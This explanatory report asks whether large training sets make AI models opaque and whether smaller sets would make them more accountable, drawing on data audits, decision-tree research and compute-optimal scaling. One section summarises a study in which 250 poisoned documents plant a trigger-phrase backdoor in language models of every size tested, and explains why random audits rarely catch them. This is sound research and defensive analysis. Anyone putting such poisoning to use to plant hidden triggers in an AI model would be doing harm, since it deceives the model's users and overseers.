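# Does the size of the training set make AI systems opaque, and would smaller sets make them more accountable?

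## What is claimed, and what opacity and data-set scale mean

Engineers build most present-day AI systems from examples instead of writing out rules. They gather the examples into a training set, then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit the examples. The training set may hold a few hundred medical records or a large part of the public web. These systems often work well even though nobody can explain them, which is why people speak of "black boxes" and "opacity". Even computer scientists struggle to say why a particular input leads to a particular output, as Beisbart noted in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the philosophical literature.

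Critics of large AI models often argue that huge training sets make the models opaque, and that smaller, hand-picked sets would make them more accountable. Others reply that opacity comes from how many adjustable numbers a model has, how it combines them and how training sets them, so cutting the data would change little. The dispute matters in practice because a legislature that wants accountable AI could require developers to publish their data, use less of it, or use simpler models, which are very different demands.

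### The claim and the reply

In its strongest form, the claim has two steps. The first is that a large training set makes a model a black box, because nobody can read that many examples, so nobody can know what the model learned from them or explain what it does. The second is that a small set would therefore make a model accountable, because people could read all of it, see what the model learned from, and remove the example that caused a fault.

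The first step appears almost in these words in official guidance. Suomi.fi's *The reasoning process of public administration cannot be unexplainable*, a guide for Finnish public bodies, attributes the black box to massive data sets, possibly from several sources, which make the algorithm's reasoning neither transparent nor comprehensible. Its example of a massive data set has thousands of data points, far fewer than the training set of any current chatbot. *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017), from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, gives a slightly different explanation, attributing the black-box effect to the complexity of passing vast quantities of data through massive networks. This leaves open whether the quantity of data or the size of the networks causes the opacity. The effect persists, and Beisbart's survey still treats its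 sources as a question for research.

The Finnish guide also connects the first step to the second. Officials must be able to justify a result if citizens are to appeal against it or claim damages, and the guide cites the AI researcher Wendell Wallach as saying that people cannot fix a harm if they cannot find its cause.

The academic critics Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in 2021 that a data set can become too large for its makers to document. In *Frugal AI* (2026), Gebru attacked the habit of using as much data and as big a model as possible, and praised small organisations such as Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which gathers speech data to revive the Māori language. Her main objection there, though, is to models without a defined task. People know what output a speech recognition system should give for an input, which they don't with ChatGPT. This is a good argument for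 narrow tools, which may well be easier to check, but one could accept all of this and still doubt that the volume of data makes a model opaque.

Even if large data sets cause opacity, it does not follow that small ones prevent it, because opacity may have other causes. Similarly, filling a car's empty tank does not make it start if the battery is also flat.

Opacity does have causes other than the size of the training set, and an episode that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described to Scallan (2026) in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* supports this. Rudin was working on the New York power grid with barely intelligible trouble tickets, cable records going back to the 1880s and many undocumented tables. A black-box method recommended repairs that made no sense, so she switched to very simple models. The power engineers could read these and helped her find errors in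 both the models and the data, after which accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. Changing the kind of model made the project intelligible without the need for a smaller data set.

This is one episode, told by the researcher whom it won over to simple models. Rudin's wider claim covers problems such as loan decisions and criminal risk scores, where noisy data leaves complex models with little advantage. Nobody has a comparably simple model that can hold a conversation. Her more broadly applicable point is that many data sets can be fit equally well by a large number of completely different models (a "Rashomon set"), some of them simple. If the same examples can yield a readable model and an unreadable one, the examples alone do not determine which one an engineer gets.

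### How training turns examples into parameters

A toy spam filter shows where a model's numbers come from. The filter stores one number for each of three words, "free", "invoice" and "meeting". For every e-mail, it adds up the numbers for the listed words that appear. If the total is above zero, the e-mail goes to the spam folder; otherwise it goes to the inbox. All three numbers start at zero. Training runs the filter on e-mails that a person has already sorted and adjusts the numbers after each mistake. If the filter misses a spam message, training adds 1 to the number for each listed word in that message. If the filter blocks a genuine message, training subtracts 1 instead.

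| E-mail | Listed words | Total | Verdict | "free" | "invoice" | "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spam) | free, invoice | 0 | wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (genuine) | invoice, meeting | 1 | wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C (genuine) | free, meeting | 0 | right | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last three columns show the filter's parameters after each e-mail. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The architecture is the fixed plan for combining the parameters to turn an input into an output. This filter has one parameter for each word, adds the parameters for the words in an e-mail, and compares the sum with zero. Training on a million more e-mails would change the values of the parameters, but there would still be three of them.

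If the filter processes the same e-mails in the order B, C, A, it gets both genuine messages right, since a total of zero means inbox, then misses the spam and finishes with 1, 1 and 0. The first filter delivers a new message whose only listed word is "invoice", while the second blocks it, although both come from the same training set. A second pass over the e-mails would make the second filter match the first in this tiny case, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

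A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns in broadly the same way. Its examples are stretches of text split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Training adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Unlike the toy filter, the model has billions of parameters, arranged in layers so that the results of one layer feed the next. The filter's number for "free" means something on its own, but what one parameter contributes in a layered network depends on a great many others.

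### Three kinds of opacity

People use "opaque" for at least three kinds of ignorance. The first is data opacity, where nobody can say what a training set contains because it is too large, undocumented or secret. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalogue from IBM, lists insufficient documentation of training data separately and classes it as a non-technical risk.

The other two terms come from Anders Søgaard, who works on language technology and philosophy at the University of Copenhagen. A model is training-opaque when human experts who inspect it cannot say how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. It is inference-opaque when they cannot say why in general it predicts an output *y* from an input *x*. A model is therefore not opaque merely because non-experts cannot understand it. Explaining one output is not enough to remove the opacity, and neither is a printout of every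 multiplication inside the model if no expert can make sense of it.

Søgaard illustrates the difference with a doctor who explains a cancer diagnosis. The doctor may point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with these symptoms turned out to have cancer. Inference-opacity rules out the first kind of explanation, and training-opacity rules out the second.

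The three conditions can occur separately. Rudin's undocumented tables were data-opaque, but engineers could read the models she built on them. The toy filter is also easy to read, but someone who had lost the order of the e-mails would have to work out how its numbers came about. They could try all six possible orders of three messages, but nobody could try every order of a million. A large network can be inference-opaque even when every line of its training set is public. Søgaard tests suspected causes by adding them one at a time to simple models. He names the number of parameters as a sufficient cause of inference-opacity, but the number of training examples is not among the five properties he examines.

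### Secrecy, and Burrell's typology

Secrecy can be mistaken for any of these conditions. When a developer withholds the data, the training records and the parameters, outsiders know as little as they would if the system were really too complex to explain. If the developer says "we cannot explain this", they cannot tell whether it is unable or unwilling to. Secrecy does not depend on the size of the training set, since a company can withhold a thousand examples as easily as a trillion.

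Secrecy about training data is also common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the companies that build large general-purpose models, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and that training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Some of that fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason not to disclose their sources, and to the developer xAI, which is fighting a Californian disclosure law partly on the ground that it exposes trade secrets. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that it is extremely hard for outsiders to check a developer's description of its data against the trained model alone, because a model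 can have memorised a text without ever reproducing it.

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank people and messages, such as spam filters and credit scores. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they are useful. Disclosure can end the secrecy and teaching can reduce the illiteracy, but neither would make a large network intelligible. Later writers have accepted this point and identified more forms of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds several, including the opacity that arises when a system under supervision behaves strategically.

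Burrell's third form of opacity involves scale, but it differs from the first step of the claim because she attributes the difficulty to the interaction between code and data, not to the data alone. A data set can be huge and still comprehensible, and the code can be clear, but their interaction becomes complex when the code runs on the data and produces the learned parameters. Burrell's "scale" also includes dimensionality, the number of properties an algorithm weighs at once, which a count of examples does not capture.

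Other typologies make a similar distinction using different terms. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates "accidental" opacity, which better documentation or less secrecy would remove, from opacity "per se", which comes from the model's complexity. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) attributes "shallow" opacity to power structures and "standard" opacity to the processing method, and adds a "deep" kind that concerns the informational content of the data.

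### Four senses of "large"

"More data" is as unclear a term as "opaque". The ICO's paper quotes a popular definition of big data by volume, velocity and variety. Velocity, the speed at which data arrive, matters little once a training set is complete. This report's question requires distinguishing four other things, which the toy filter can illustrate.

Its owner might collect a million e-mails instead of three, which gives her more examples. She might record more properties of each e-mail, such as the sender, the hour and the number of links, and with this architecture each new property adds a parameter. She might include Finnish messages and unfamiliar kinds of fraud, which makes the set more varied whether or not it gets longer. Or the same advertisement might appear ten thousand times, which raises the token count but adds hardly anything new to learn.

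A data set can be small by one measure and large by another. A set of three hundred patients has few records, but if each record holds twenty thousand gene readings, nobody can take it in at a glance. "Smaller" is ambiguous in the same way. Deleting duplicates may halve a set and lose almost nothing, while deleting every language except English changes what a model can learn. The Finnish guide conflates the number of data points with the number of sources, and a critic who asks for smaller sets needs to say which kind of growth to reverse.

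### What accountability requires

Most definitions of accountability in this field go back to Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His 2007 definition, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) adopts, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) adds redress for people who were harmed. Together these give a working definition of accountability, in which somebody can make an identifiable party explain a system's behaviour, answer for it and correct it.

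The party held to account has to be a person or an organisation. Fining a spam filter, for example, would achieve nothing, but fining its owner might. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks whether AI itself can be held to account and concludes that, too often, people today can neither question it nor sanction it.

Inference-opacity prevents people from explaining a model's individual outputs, which are what people most often want explained. If a bank refuses an applicant on a model's advice, no one can tell her what in her file counted against her. Training-opacity prevents people from explaining how the model came to behave as it does. It also prevents the most thorough correction, which is to remove the examples responsible and train again. Data opacity prevents the same correction at an earlier step, because no one can find the examples to remove. It also keeps people from learning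 that they have grounds for complaint, for instance that a developer used their book or their medical record.

Secrecy undermines answerability because a forum cannot judge what the actor will not show it. Even full disclosure of a training set's contents may not be enough, since Bovens's definition requires justification as well as information. Orr argues that a list of the contents does not show why the developer chose them or how anyone could contest the choice.

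Answerability is less affected by the other three conditions than the two-step claim suggests. Courts can hold a dog's owner liable without knowing why the dog acted, and a legislature can treat the owner of an inscrutable model in the same way. Some correction also remains possible, since an agency can withdraw the model or have an official decide the case afresh. Wallach's remark is therefore too strong for the individual decision. It applies better to the model itself, because a developer who can't diagnose a fault can only try changes and test the results. Conversely, a filter with three readable parameters, trained on three readable e-mails, is accountable to nobody if no one has the power to make its owner respond. For this reason, *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, keeps accountability broader than interpretability.

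## Data sets too large to read or document

Of the three kinds of opacity, data opacity is the most obviously linked to size, because people cannot say what a training set contains if it is too large for them to read. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known argument to this effect in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on whether language models can be too big.

### Documentation debt

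Developers can copy text from much of the web with little effort, but Bender and colleagues argue that such a collection does not necessarily reflect how people in general see the world. OpenAI gathered the training pages for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters can skew a collection further. Google's C4 corpus leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which removes pornography but also some of what LGBTQ people write for each other. Developers therefore have to examine a data set to learn what it contains, because they cannot infer this from its size.

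Developers often don't document a data set while it is growing, and afterwards it is too large to document. Bender and colleagues call this documentation debt. Documentation could allow someone to connect a harmful pattern in a model to a pattern in its data, try to reduce it, and perhaps hold the developer to account. Without it, the harm continues and the people affected have no recourse. Bender and colleagues propose that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document thoroughly within that budget.

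The rule sets no fixed limit, since a company that can pay a thousand archivists may collect more than a university laboratory. Small sets are not necessarily well documented either. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, checked more than 1,800 text data sets of the kind developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. These sets are usually far smaller than the web collections. According to MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence*, more than 70% of the licence information was missing, and error rates exceeded 50%. People had neglected to document these sets, but it could still be done. The team traced them to their origins and cut the share with unspecified licences to 30%.

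The argument concerns the data, not the model's inner workings. If Bender and colleagues are right, the size of the training set causes data opacity and makes training-opacity harder to remedy, because nobody can relate the parameters to examples nobody knows. Inference-opacity needs a separate argument, since it can persist even when the whole training set is public.

### How long reading would take

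A person who reads 250 words a minute full time, or about 2,000 hours a year, would read 30 million words a year. Large language models had training sets of about 15 trillion tokens by 2024. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words, which would take one person 375,000 years to read. A collection of 100 million words would take a little over three years.

Most open collections fall between these extremes. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens in ten of them, including OpenWebText (an open imitation of GPT-2's training set) and mC4-en (the largest). They split text into tokens slightly differently, so the reading times for their corpora are approximate.

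| Text | Tokens | Years of reading for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 133 million | 3.3 |
| OpenWebText | 7.8 billion | 190 |
| C4 | 154 billion | 3,800 |
| mC4-en | 2.7 trillion | 68,000 |
| A large recent training set | 15 trillion | 375,000 |

These figures support the critics' point that modern training sets are too large for anyone to read, but they also show that moderate cuts would not fix this. If a developer deleted 99.9% of the 15 trillion tokens, reading the rest would still take 375 years. For a small team to read a set in full, it would have to be smaller than every set in the table except the first, or not much bigger.

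People can document a collection without reading all of it. Librarians catalogue books they have not read, and pollsters describe a country after talking to a thousand people. The obvious shortcut for a large data set is to read a random sample.

### What a random sample misses

Sampling works well for anything common. If 1% of documents contain insults, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten, and the chance of seeing none is around one in 23,000.

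Random sampling works badly for finding rare documents. Suppose a data set of a billion documents contains 250 harmful ones, and auditors read a million documents chosen at random, or 0.1% of the set. They have a 99.9% chance of missing any given harmful document and about a 78% chance (0.999^250) of missing all 250, so the audit finds at least one only about 22% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the auditors would have to read about 12 million documents. At the average length of a page in C4, that is nearly 130 years of work for one person, compared with about 11 for the first audit.

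This matters only if 250 documents in a billion can affect a model's behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the rest of the training data would dilute their effect. The team, from a project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the team also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 "poisoned" documents into every training set. These were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

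The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

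The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the further training that companies normally give a model before release, and in a related experiment extra training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also designed their documents to have an effect, so it does not follow that any 250 bad web pages can change a model.

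Still, the result is a reason not to ignore even a tiny share of the data. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays at about 250 while the set grows, an audit of fixed size becomes less likely to find any of them. A sample of a million documents would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one if the set held 50 million documents, but only a 22% chance if it held a billion. Smaller sets are therefore easier to audit, and developers who gather data from fewer places also give attackers fewer places to plant documents. But the poisoned documents worked just as well in the smallest sets Souly and colleagues used, and even those would take one person well over a century to read.

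The 22% figure also depends on auditors recognising a harmful document when they draw one. Gibberish may not stand out, because the web is full of it. Elazar and colleagues counted about nine million places in C4 with ten question marks in a row. They read 100 documents containing such strings and could make no sense of 18.

### What auditors found in open collections

Researchers have done a good deal of the work of documenting web-scale data sets after the fact, wherever developers let them see the data. This counts against the strongest form of the documentation debt claim, which is that nobody will manage to document such a set once it has been built.

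In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million documents from a snapshot of the web made in April 2019. The largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them. About 34 million tokens came from American military websites. The corpus also contained parts of the tests that researchers use to grade language models. For tests that ask for written text, such as a summary, between 2% and 25% of the expected answers appeared word for word in C4, so a model trained on it could score well by copying.

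Dodge and colleagues also checked which documents the list of "bad" words had removed. Using software that infers a text's dialect, they estimated that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Bender and colleagues had predicted this kind of loss but had not been able to measure it.

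Elazar and colleagues then built general tools for searching and counting, and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents in two of the corpora were duplicates. They estimated that mC4-en contained 201 million e-mail addresses and four billion phone numbers. The longest document in two of the corpora was an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, which would take a full-time reader eight months to read. They searched four of the corpora for 82 tests and found little or no leakage for 67 of them, a more reassuring result than the C4 audit might suggest. People assembling a new corpus at the time used the findings to fix errors in how they removed duplicates.

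So at least some of the missing documentation can be added later, but not all of it. Dodge and colleagues note that good documentation is supposed to describe the people who wrote a text, and a copied web page often gives no information about them. Nobody can recover that information later by counting.

LAION-5B, a set of some five billion links to captioned images, appeared in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel searched it for child sexual abuse material at the Stanford Internet Observatory and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. The search covered only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B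 AI training dataset* (2023), so the true number is probably higher. At the rate of 3,226 in five billion, or about one in 1.5 million, a random audit of a million images would have had slightly less than an even chance of including one suspected instance.

LAION, the organisation behind the data set, withdrew it, but this did not remove existing copies. Stanford's researchers urged anyone who had built a training set from it to delete or clean theirs, Fortune (2023) reported. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024.

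Later collections have similar problems. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion captioned images. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. The makers had honestly warned in their documentation that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present, but they did not know what was there.

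### What search tools and classifiers can and cannot do

The audits suggest that people can examine a training set without reading all of it, just as they use search engines to find things on the web. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 overview, describes search indexes for several large training sets, maps that group documents by topic, and tools that check whether a given piece of code was in the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches a model's training text for wording from the model's output. With such tools, a writer can learn in seconds whether an open corpus contains her book, which sampling would not have told her.

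How much a search tool finds depends on how much its user already knows. A user who has the exact words can search for them, but one who knows only the form of a thing, such as an e-mail address, has to search for a pattern, with mixed results. When Elazar and colleagues checked samples of their matches by hand, 100% of the e-mail addresses from one web corpus were correct, but only 7% of the phone numbers from a set of image captions were. These percentages account for false matches but not for items the search missed, such as a phone number written in an unexpected way.

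Software finds known images of abuse by reducing each image in a data set to a short fingerprint and comparing it with lists of fingerprints that child-protection organisations maintain. 404 Media reported that LAION removed 2,236 links from its set this way. The method works very well for images on the lists, but investigators have to combine it with other techniques, as Thiel did, to find new ones.

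A classifier, a model trained to recognise a category such as faces or abusive language, can find things that nobody has listed. It also makes mistakes, and in a data set this large even a small error rate produces an enormous number of them. To blur faces, CommonPool's makers used a free detector that found 90.5% of them in their own comparison, while a commercial alternative found 93.8%. Hong and colleagues estimated that the free tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. Abusive language is harder to detect because people disagree about what counts. Bender and colleagues note that one widely used toxicity classifier gave sentences higher scores merely for mentioning marginalised groups. A better classifier would make fewer such errors, but someone would still have to measure them by reading a sample, which would miss rare failures just as it misses rare documents.

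The hardest problems to find in a data set are the ones nobody has thought to look for. Bender and colleagues observe that an auditor who checks for bias has to decide in advance which groups to check, and American researchers tend to choose categories from American law. Similarly, nobody can search for an attacker's secret phrase without knowing it. Tools have therefore made large data sets less opaque but have not solved the problem. They work well on content that is common, already known or easy to describe, and much less well on a few hundred unusual documents of a kind nobody expected.

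Searching a training set also requires access to it, which most leading developers do not give, and a law that obliges a company to summarise its sources does not let anyone search them. Even people who find something in the data may not be able to get it removed. Hong and colleagues recount that when one person discovered their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of LAION answered that the website hosting the images was responsible. This person already had the information that documentation is supposed to provide, but still had no recourse.

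### The same data in different models

Even an auditor who knew everything in a training set would still find it hard to predict what adding more data would do to a model. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) gives an unpleasant example. It compares CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image. Some were trained on LAION's set of 400 million images, and others of the same design on its set of two billion. The researchers showed each model standardised portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt, and recorded which of eight captions it scored highest, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

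The table gives the percentage of men in each group whom the models labelled "criminal", with the smaller data set first.

| Model | Parameters | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

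More data made the label less frequent for every group of men in the two smaller models, but far more frequent in the larger one. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the study by saying that larger training sets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, which is true of only one of the three models.

For Black men, the larger model's average score for "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points while its score for "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" hardly moved, so the change was mostly from one insulting label to another. Birhane and colleagues say that such results are brittle and that a different choice of captions could reverse them. They also had only one large model design to test. The bigger data set differed in composition as well as size, because LAION had relaxed its rule for how closely a caption must match its image. The effects of data volume,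 composition and model size are therefore hard to separate here.

These models are old and small by the standards of 2026, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones. In Souly and colleagues' later experiment, the effect of the added documents barely changed with size. That experiment had a cleaner design because the team trained every model and controlled what went into each set. Scale evidently does not push every behaviour in the same direction. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier audit that Birhane also worked on, compared the captions in the same two data sets. According to the Mozilla Foundation, it found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. Good documentation would record that difference, but knowing it would not have let anyone predict which of the three models would get worse.

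## How more data can make a model larger

More data may lead to a larger model, and people find larger models harder to follow. If so, a model trained on a huge set would be opaque even to someone who had read all the data. This gives critics who blame data volume for opacity a better argument than the impossibility of reading a training set.

The training method determines whether more data leads to a larger model. Some methods add parts to the model as they work through the examples. With neural networks, the layered models behind chatbots, the developer fixes the number of parameters before training starts.

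### Decision trees that keep growing

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. In a bank's tree, the first question might be whether an applicant earns more than £30,000, and the next, for those who do, whether they have ever missed a payment. The training program picks the question that best separates good borrowers from bad ones, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats this on each group until the group contains only one kind of borrower or no useful questions remain.

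Nobody sets the number of questions in a tree in advance, so it can grow with the data even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the bank records only account numbers, and whether a borrower repays is as random as a coin toss. A tree that gets every example right needs a separate prediction for each unbroken run of repayers or defaulters when borrowers are listed by account number. A hundred borrowers form about 50 such runs on average, and 10,000 form about 5,000, so the tree grows in proportion to the data.

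Real data mixes patterns with noise, so tree-building programs also prune, removing branches that do not seem to help with new cases. Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, tested five pruning methods on 19 data sets. They built trees from 5% of the available examples, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and looked for the point where accuracy came within 1% of the full set's. Beyond that point, the trees often kept growing almost linearly with the number of examples.

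Oates and Jensen's most striking results are for C4.5, a standard tree-building program, with its default pruning method. On 16 of the 19 data sets, accuracy levelled off before the program had all the examples, but the tree kept growing. Stopping when accuracy levelled off made these trees 38% smaller on average and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even that loss may mean little, because the smaller tree was more accurate on eight of the data sets and less accurate on the other eight.

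Oates and Jensen removed training examples at random and changed nothing else, so their result is good evidence that more data can make a model larger. They also re-examined a method that produces smaller trees by discarding outliers from the training set, and found that much of the reduction came simply from having fewer examples. If a small, hand-picked training set produces a simpler model, much of that simplicity may likewise come from the set's size rather than from how the examples were chosen.

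### Faulty pruning and useful growth

Three of the five pruning methods failed to stop the growth, which suggests that the pruning was at least partly at fault. In *Large Datasets Lead to Overly Complex Models* (1998), Oates and Jensen traced the problem to the bottom of the tree, where each branch is based on too few examples for the program to estimate its value accurately. A larger training set does not solve this, because the program uses the extra examples to add more questions to the tree until the lowest branches are again based on only a few.

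*Building simple models* (Jensen, Oates and Cohen, 1997) describes a related mistake, in which the program compares many possible branches without allowing for how many it has tried. If it tests 100 useless branches, and each has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, the chance that at least one will look useful is over 99%. The remedy is to adjust for the number of comparisons, for example by keeping a branch only if luck would produce such a good result at most once in 2,000 tries. The chance of keeping any of the 100 useless branches is then about 5%.

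But some of the growth comes with better accuracy. In *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* (1991), Jason Catlett trained C4.5 on 3,000 or 5,000 examples from each of ten noisy domains, including thyroid diagnosis and the board game Othello, and then on random halves of those sets. The trees from the full sets were about 30% to 90% larger, and more accurate in all ten domains. In Othello the error rate fell from 20.8% to 16.8%. In six of the ten domains the gain was under one percentage point, which Oates and Jensen would probably have counted as no gain under their 1% rule, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

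Noise seems to strongly affect how much a tree grows with more data. On noise-free data from the Space Shuttle, Catlett found that tree size grew more like the cube root of the number of examples, so eight times the data would only double the tree's size.

Catlett agreed that large trees are incomprehensible and wanted to know how to get a good small one. Catlett grew trees on the full sets and cut them down to the size of trees grown on a tenth of the data. The cut-down trees were more accurate in every domain. A bank that wants a tree with only 20 questions should therefore grow it on all its records and then cut it back, because a tree of the same size grown on fewer records would make more mistakes.

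A large tree can also be less opaque than its size suggests. If its branches are evenly balanced, a tree with 1,000 verdicts reaches each one in about ten questions, and a loan officer can read ten questions to a rejected applicant. Describing how the tree behaves in general is much harder, because it requires keeping all 1,000 verdicts in mind.

### Models that store their examples

Other models grow because they keep the training examples. To judge a loan application, a nearest-neighbour model might look up the five most similar past applicants and predict the outcome most of them had. If the bank has a million past applicants, the model stores a million records.

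Data and size could not be more closely linked than they are here, yet the link barely makes a single decision harder to explain. The applicant needs to see only five records, and the bank can tell her that people like her defaulted, much as the doctor in Søgaard's example points to earlier patients. As long as people can understand how the model measures similarity, the explanation is about as easy with a million records as with a hundred.

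A support-vector machine keeps only the training examples that lie near the boundary between two classes or on the wrong side of it. On noisy data, the number of these examples tends to grow with the training set. In its common non-linear form, the machine compares a new case with every example it has kept and adds up the weighted results, so explaining one decision may involve thousands of past cases. How hard a model is to explain therefore depends on how it combines its parts as well as on how many it has.

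### How a computing budget links data and parameters

A neural network, like the toy spam filter, keeps the same number of parameters however many examples it trains on. OpenAI set the size of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, at 175 billion parameters before training it. More data leads to a larger network only when a developer chooses a larger one in response.

Developers have a rule for making this choice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing should divide it between a bigger model and more text. The team, at the Google subsidiary DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

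L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a", for example, the next word could be "coffee" or "taxi". A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The first shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training set grows, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs.

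Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the total C is therefore about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens.

At the best division, a small shift either way gains nothing. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term, A/N^α, by about α%. It also forces the developer to cut D by about 1%, which raises the data term, B/D^β, by about β%. These two changes cancel out when

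α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and D is whatever the budget then allows. The estimates of α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to one half. A budget 100 times larger therefore calls for about ten times as many parameters and about ten times as many tokens, and the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes.

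Hoffmann and colleagues put that ratio at roughly 20, but the constants they published for this formula imply about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to the program that fitted the formula, which had stopped before it reached the best values. Their own fit has E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and it is consistent with a ratio of about 20.

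For example, DeepMind used 5.76 × 10^23 operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. For that compute budget, N times D must equal 9.6 × 10^22. With the corrected constants, G is about 0.12, so the best model has about 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion training tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The table compares three ways of using the same budget, with losses from the corrected formula.

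| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 1.2 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.97 |
| 8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,500 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 2.02 |

DeepMind tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher's training had required. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

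A developer whose computing budget grows should enlarge both the training set and the model, so the two tend to grow together. This rule doesn't show that more data makes models larger, because the budget drives both increases. If the budget stays the same, more data means a smaller model. Chinchilla, for example, had the same computing budget as Gopher but more than four times as many training tokens and a quarter of the parameters.

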